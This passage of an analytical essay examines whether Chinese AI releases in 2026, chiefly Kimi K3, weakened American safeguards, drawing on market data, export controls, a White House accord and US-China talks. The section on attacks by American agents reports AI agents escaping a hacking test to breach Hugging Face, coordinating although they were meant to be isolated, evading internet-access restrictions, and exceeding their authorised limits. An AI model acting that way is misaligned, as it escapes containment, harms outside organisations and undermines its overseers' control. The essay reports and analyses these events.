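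## Whether the same pattern returned in 2026

If news of a smaller American lead reliably weakens safeguards, two Chinese releases in 2026 should have weakened them again. DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Only K3 changed many people's minds about the size of the lead. Over the next few months, American companies paused some of their training and the government tightened its chip rules, so the pattern of early 2025 did not simply repeat. But American AI agents had also attacked real computer systems that summer, which gave companies a reason for caution despite the pressure K3 put on them to move faster.

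### DeepSeek V4

According to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* column, V4 has a Pro version with 1.6 trillion parameters and a Flash version with 284 billion. The column says Pro can take in a million tokens at once, enough for several books, and calls the release "an even bigger deal" than R1.

Few other people reacted that way. The Council on Foreign Relations described the response as muted, and CAISI put V4 about eight months behind the best American models. The White House did accuse Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" distillation, but that was the day before V4 came out.

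V4 is therefore a weak test of the theory, though it shows that a strong open model from DeepSeek is not enough by itself to cause a shock.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot was three years old and had roughly 300 employees when it released K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. That put it third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

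Kimi K3's release made some confident predictions look wrong. A week earlier, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese developers were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, argued that export controls and the large American investment in data centres both rest on the assumption that computing power determines capability. This is close to the second premise of the common-cause argument, although she did not include safety rules or company promises. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* cites analysts who thought K3 had narrowed the American lead and exposed the limits of chip controls.

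American officials said Moonshot had distilled American models. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence for this. Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind told followers that distillation alone could not explain the results.

K3 differed from R1 most in price. Taboga compares developers' prices in dollars per million tokens and the cost of running each model through the whole Artificial Analysis index.

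| Model | Input price | Output price | Cost of the full index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

R1 had been 27 times cheaper than o1, whereas K3 cost half as much per output token as GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 produced about 130 million tokens on the index, compared with 63 million for the median model, so the actual saving was 29%. It was also the slowest model in the table.

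Moonshot also ran short of computing capacity. It stopped accepting new subscribers two days after the launch, as Liu (2026) reports in *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled*. Somaia concluded that a small company can find ways to build a leading model with fewer chips, even if it can't afford to serve one.

In January 2025, people learned both that China was close behind and that leading AI might be cheap. They learned mainly the first from K3, so the K3 case is useful for working out which of the two had mattered to investors and officials.

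### Two market falls of the same size

Taboga measured share prices around both releases. The broad American indices fell by almost the same amount each time, but different companies lost value.

| Index or company | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
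| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | No data | −35.1% |

He argues that R1 changed investors' view of how much computing AI requires, so they sold shares in the companies that supply it. K3 cost nearly as much as its American rivals, so investors learned only that there was one more credible supplier at the existing price. That most threatened companies that sold similar models and had little other business, such as Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open model until K3 overtook it. Alibaba and Tencent also publish open models, but they have large other businesses, and their shares barely moved.

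This is plausible, but the July figures are even harder to interpret than the January ones. As in January, companies were reporting earnings. Investors were also already revaluing chip shares, and the conflict between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Taboga doesn't try to separate these influences from K3's. The July fall was also more gradual, since it took two days of trading to match the January fall, which took one.

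The losses at Z.ai and MiniMax cannot be compared with 2025 because Taboga has no January 2025 prices for either company. R1 might have hit them just as hard. Nvidia provides better evidence because its share price is available for both periods. It fell 17% after R1 and less than 5% after K3, which suggests that investors did not take K3 as proof that the world needed fewer chips.

### Export controls and access after K3

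Officials responded to K3 by threatening China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and trade blacklisting were "on the table" (Thorbecke, *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for 'Open' AI*). Stan (2026, *White House*) reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

In November the US government restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. It had reasons besides K3. There were reports of smuggling, and Jensen Huang, the best-known advocate of selling chips to China, had resigned from Nvidia. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who shared Huang's view, was facing criticism over his relationship with Huang. On 20 November Trump said he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would accept selling it no chips at all, though he also warned that China would then make its own.

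The new rule will take time to work. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that some data-centre operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. Kyle Chan, now at Brookings, told Lin that American defences against distillation would hurt Chinese companies sooner, because developers use copied answers to refine a model after its main training, while limits on foreign chips affect the main training itself. Chan expects the American lead to widen in the near term.

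News of a smaller lead strengthened the case for chip controls, as it had after R1. This time the tightening has lasted until at least December, whereas trade talks undid the H20 restriction within three months.

Moonshot weakened control of access further by publishing K3's weights later in July. Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing allowed it. He attributed three-quarters of the decision to Chinese officials' failure to take the dangers of AI seriously and the rest to a shortage of chips, since a company that can't serve many customers itself gives up less by letting others run its model. If he is right, export controls limited China's chip supply as intended, and in doing so weakened control of access. That would directly link the two safeguards, without requiring any change in beliefs about the lead. However, Ball's proportions are guesses, and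 his employer competes with open models.

On OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, closed models from the four leading American AI companies handled 62% of tokens in a week of January 2026 and 23% in the week after K3's release. Use of these models still grew, but use of other models grew much faster. Most of this shift must have happened before K3's release, because K3 was only a few days old.

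Ball had predicted that officials would create enough legal uncertainty to deter regulated companies from using Chinese models, for instance through Federal Reserve warnings about possible backdoors, but would not ban the models. The plan to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models is a mild version of this approach.

### Attacks by American agents

On 16 July, the day K3 came out, the model-sharing site Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that the intruders were probably its own AI agents, which had escaped from a test of hacking ability. In an August investigation, METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

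The companies slowed down in several ways:

- Within two weeks of K3's release, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier".
- On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold until 28 August.
- On 31 August Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
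- On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it.
- In late September OpenAI paused more of its training after another agent got around restrictions on internet access. It also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

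K3 was near the frontier, anyone could download it, and British and American testers had found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. It fit OpenAI's competitor clause, which describes a careless rival, much better than R1 did. Yet no company is known to have announced a reduction in safeguards under such a clause, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a close rival makes companies drop their precautions.

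But the pauses only partly test those clauses, which make sense mainly for misuse. The pauses concerned accidents, and OpenAI had good reason to fix its own agents whatever Moonshot did.

The pauses were also short. Two weeks is about a thirteenth of a six-month lead. In September, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

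There were also signs of haste. Eight days after K3, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 and topped the Artificial Analysis index. Taboga mentions speculation that American companies keep finished models in reserve for such occasions, but found no public evidence of this. Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new model in eight days, so K3 could at most have affected the release date.

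### The White House accord

Trump resisted slowing AI throughout the autumn, often citing competition. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A Bloomberg columnist quoted by Semafor had predicted in July that China's progress would be a "gift" to American AI companies arguing against regulation.

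On 29 September, after two months of news about agents, Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI.) The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes the four layers of protection that the one-page document asks of each company:

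1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and keep them from hacking into systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of the board that oversees the rest.

All four layers are meant to protect against one company's mistakes, and that company chooses who runs them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor and no standard method of testing. Nobody can enforce it, although it leaves open the possibility of making its measures law. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

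The accord still added something to the federal position just before K3, because the companies publicly accepted outside evaluation. It is weaker than the January 2025 position in one respect, because Biden's order had required developers to report safety tests to the government.

Bessent argued most clearly that competition with China was a reason not to slow down. In a 20 November interview quoted in Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), he said that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", and that the best defence was for American companies to stay at the frontier. The first claim was untrue, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed attacks by their own models that summer. The second might still be right about defence against foreign hackers, but a larger American lead would not have protected Hugging Face from OpenAI's models.

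Some politicians drew the opposite conclusion. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, who wanted lawmakers to "pause advanced AI development with urgency". She was responding to an essay by Meta's chief AI officer about the danger of losing control, so the argument for caution again came from fear of the technology, rather than the fear of China that motivated the argument for speed.

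### Talks with China

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September to start a regular dialogue on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives November as the deadline for the dialogue's next meeting. On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, neither side had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after a warning, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

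The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent reported the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. VOA found nothing about this in any written statement from the talks. China's foreign ministry mentioned only preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that it is unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

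Trump went further at a press conference on 20 November. He said AI "may be too super", so he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had argued that regulation would help China win, and notes that he was under pressure from growing technology outages in the United States. He also described AI as a race, telling reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", yet he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

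By early December the dialogue had produced an agreement to set up a warning channel, an oral understanding about military AI and a promise of guardrails, but no terms had been published for any of them. Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

Even this modest result counts against one version of the theory, in which a smaller lead forces governments to go faster. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) warned in July that a crackdown on Chinese models could undo progress in safety talks with Beijing. Washington restricted chips instead, announcing the new rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The talks went ahead anyway, perhaps because neither side had yet agreed to give up much.

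### How much one repetition can establish

K3 is the only real repetition of the DeepSeek shock, since V4 left most people's beliefs about the lead intact. It lacks the largest complication of the first episode, a change of president. In January 2025 a new president took office on the day R1 was released, and federal safety rules weakened. The same president was in office before and after K3's release in July 2026, and nothing like the repeal of Biden's order followed. This fits the view that the election caused the repeal.

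A single case provides less evidence about how company commitments respond to a smaller lead. Suppose commitments weaken after news of a smaller lead 80% of the time if there is a reliable effect, and 20% of the time, for other reasons, if there is no effect. If one counts the commitments as having held after K3, that result had a probability of 0.2 with the effect and 0.8 without it, so it favours "no reliable effect" by 4 to 1.

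But the agents' attacks could have hidden an effect. Suppose they had an even chance of preventing any weakening that would otherwise have happened. The probabilities then become

with the effect: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

without it: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

The ratio falls to 1.5 to 1, which is hardly evidence. The inputs are invented, but any assumption that the attacks strongly influenced the companies gives the same result, and the companies' own explanations suggest that the attacks did. K3 might have made OpenAI and Anthropic pause for less time than they otherwise would have, but nobody outside the companies could tell.

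The calm after K3 might also be partly because there were fewer safeguards left to weaken than after R1. Trump had ended the federal reporting duty long before July 2026, and in February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its strictest promise to stop.
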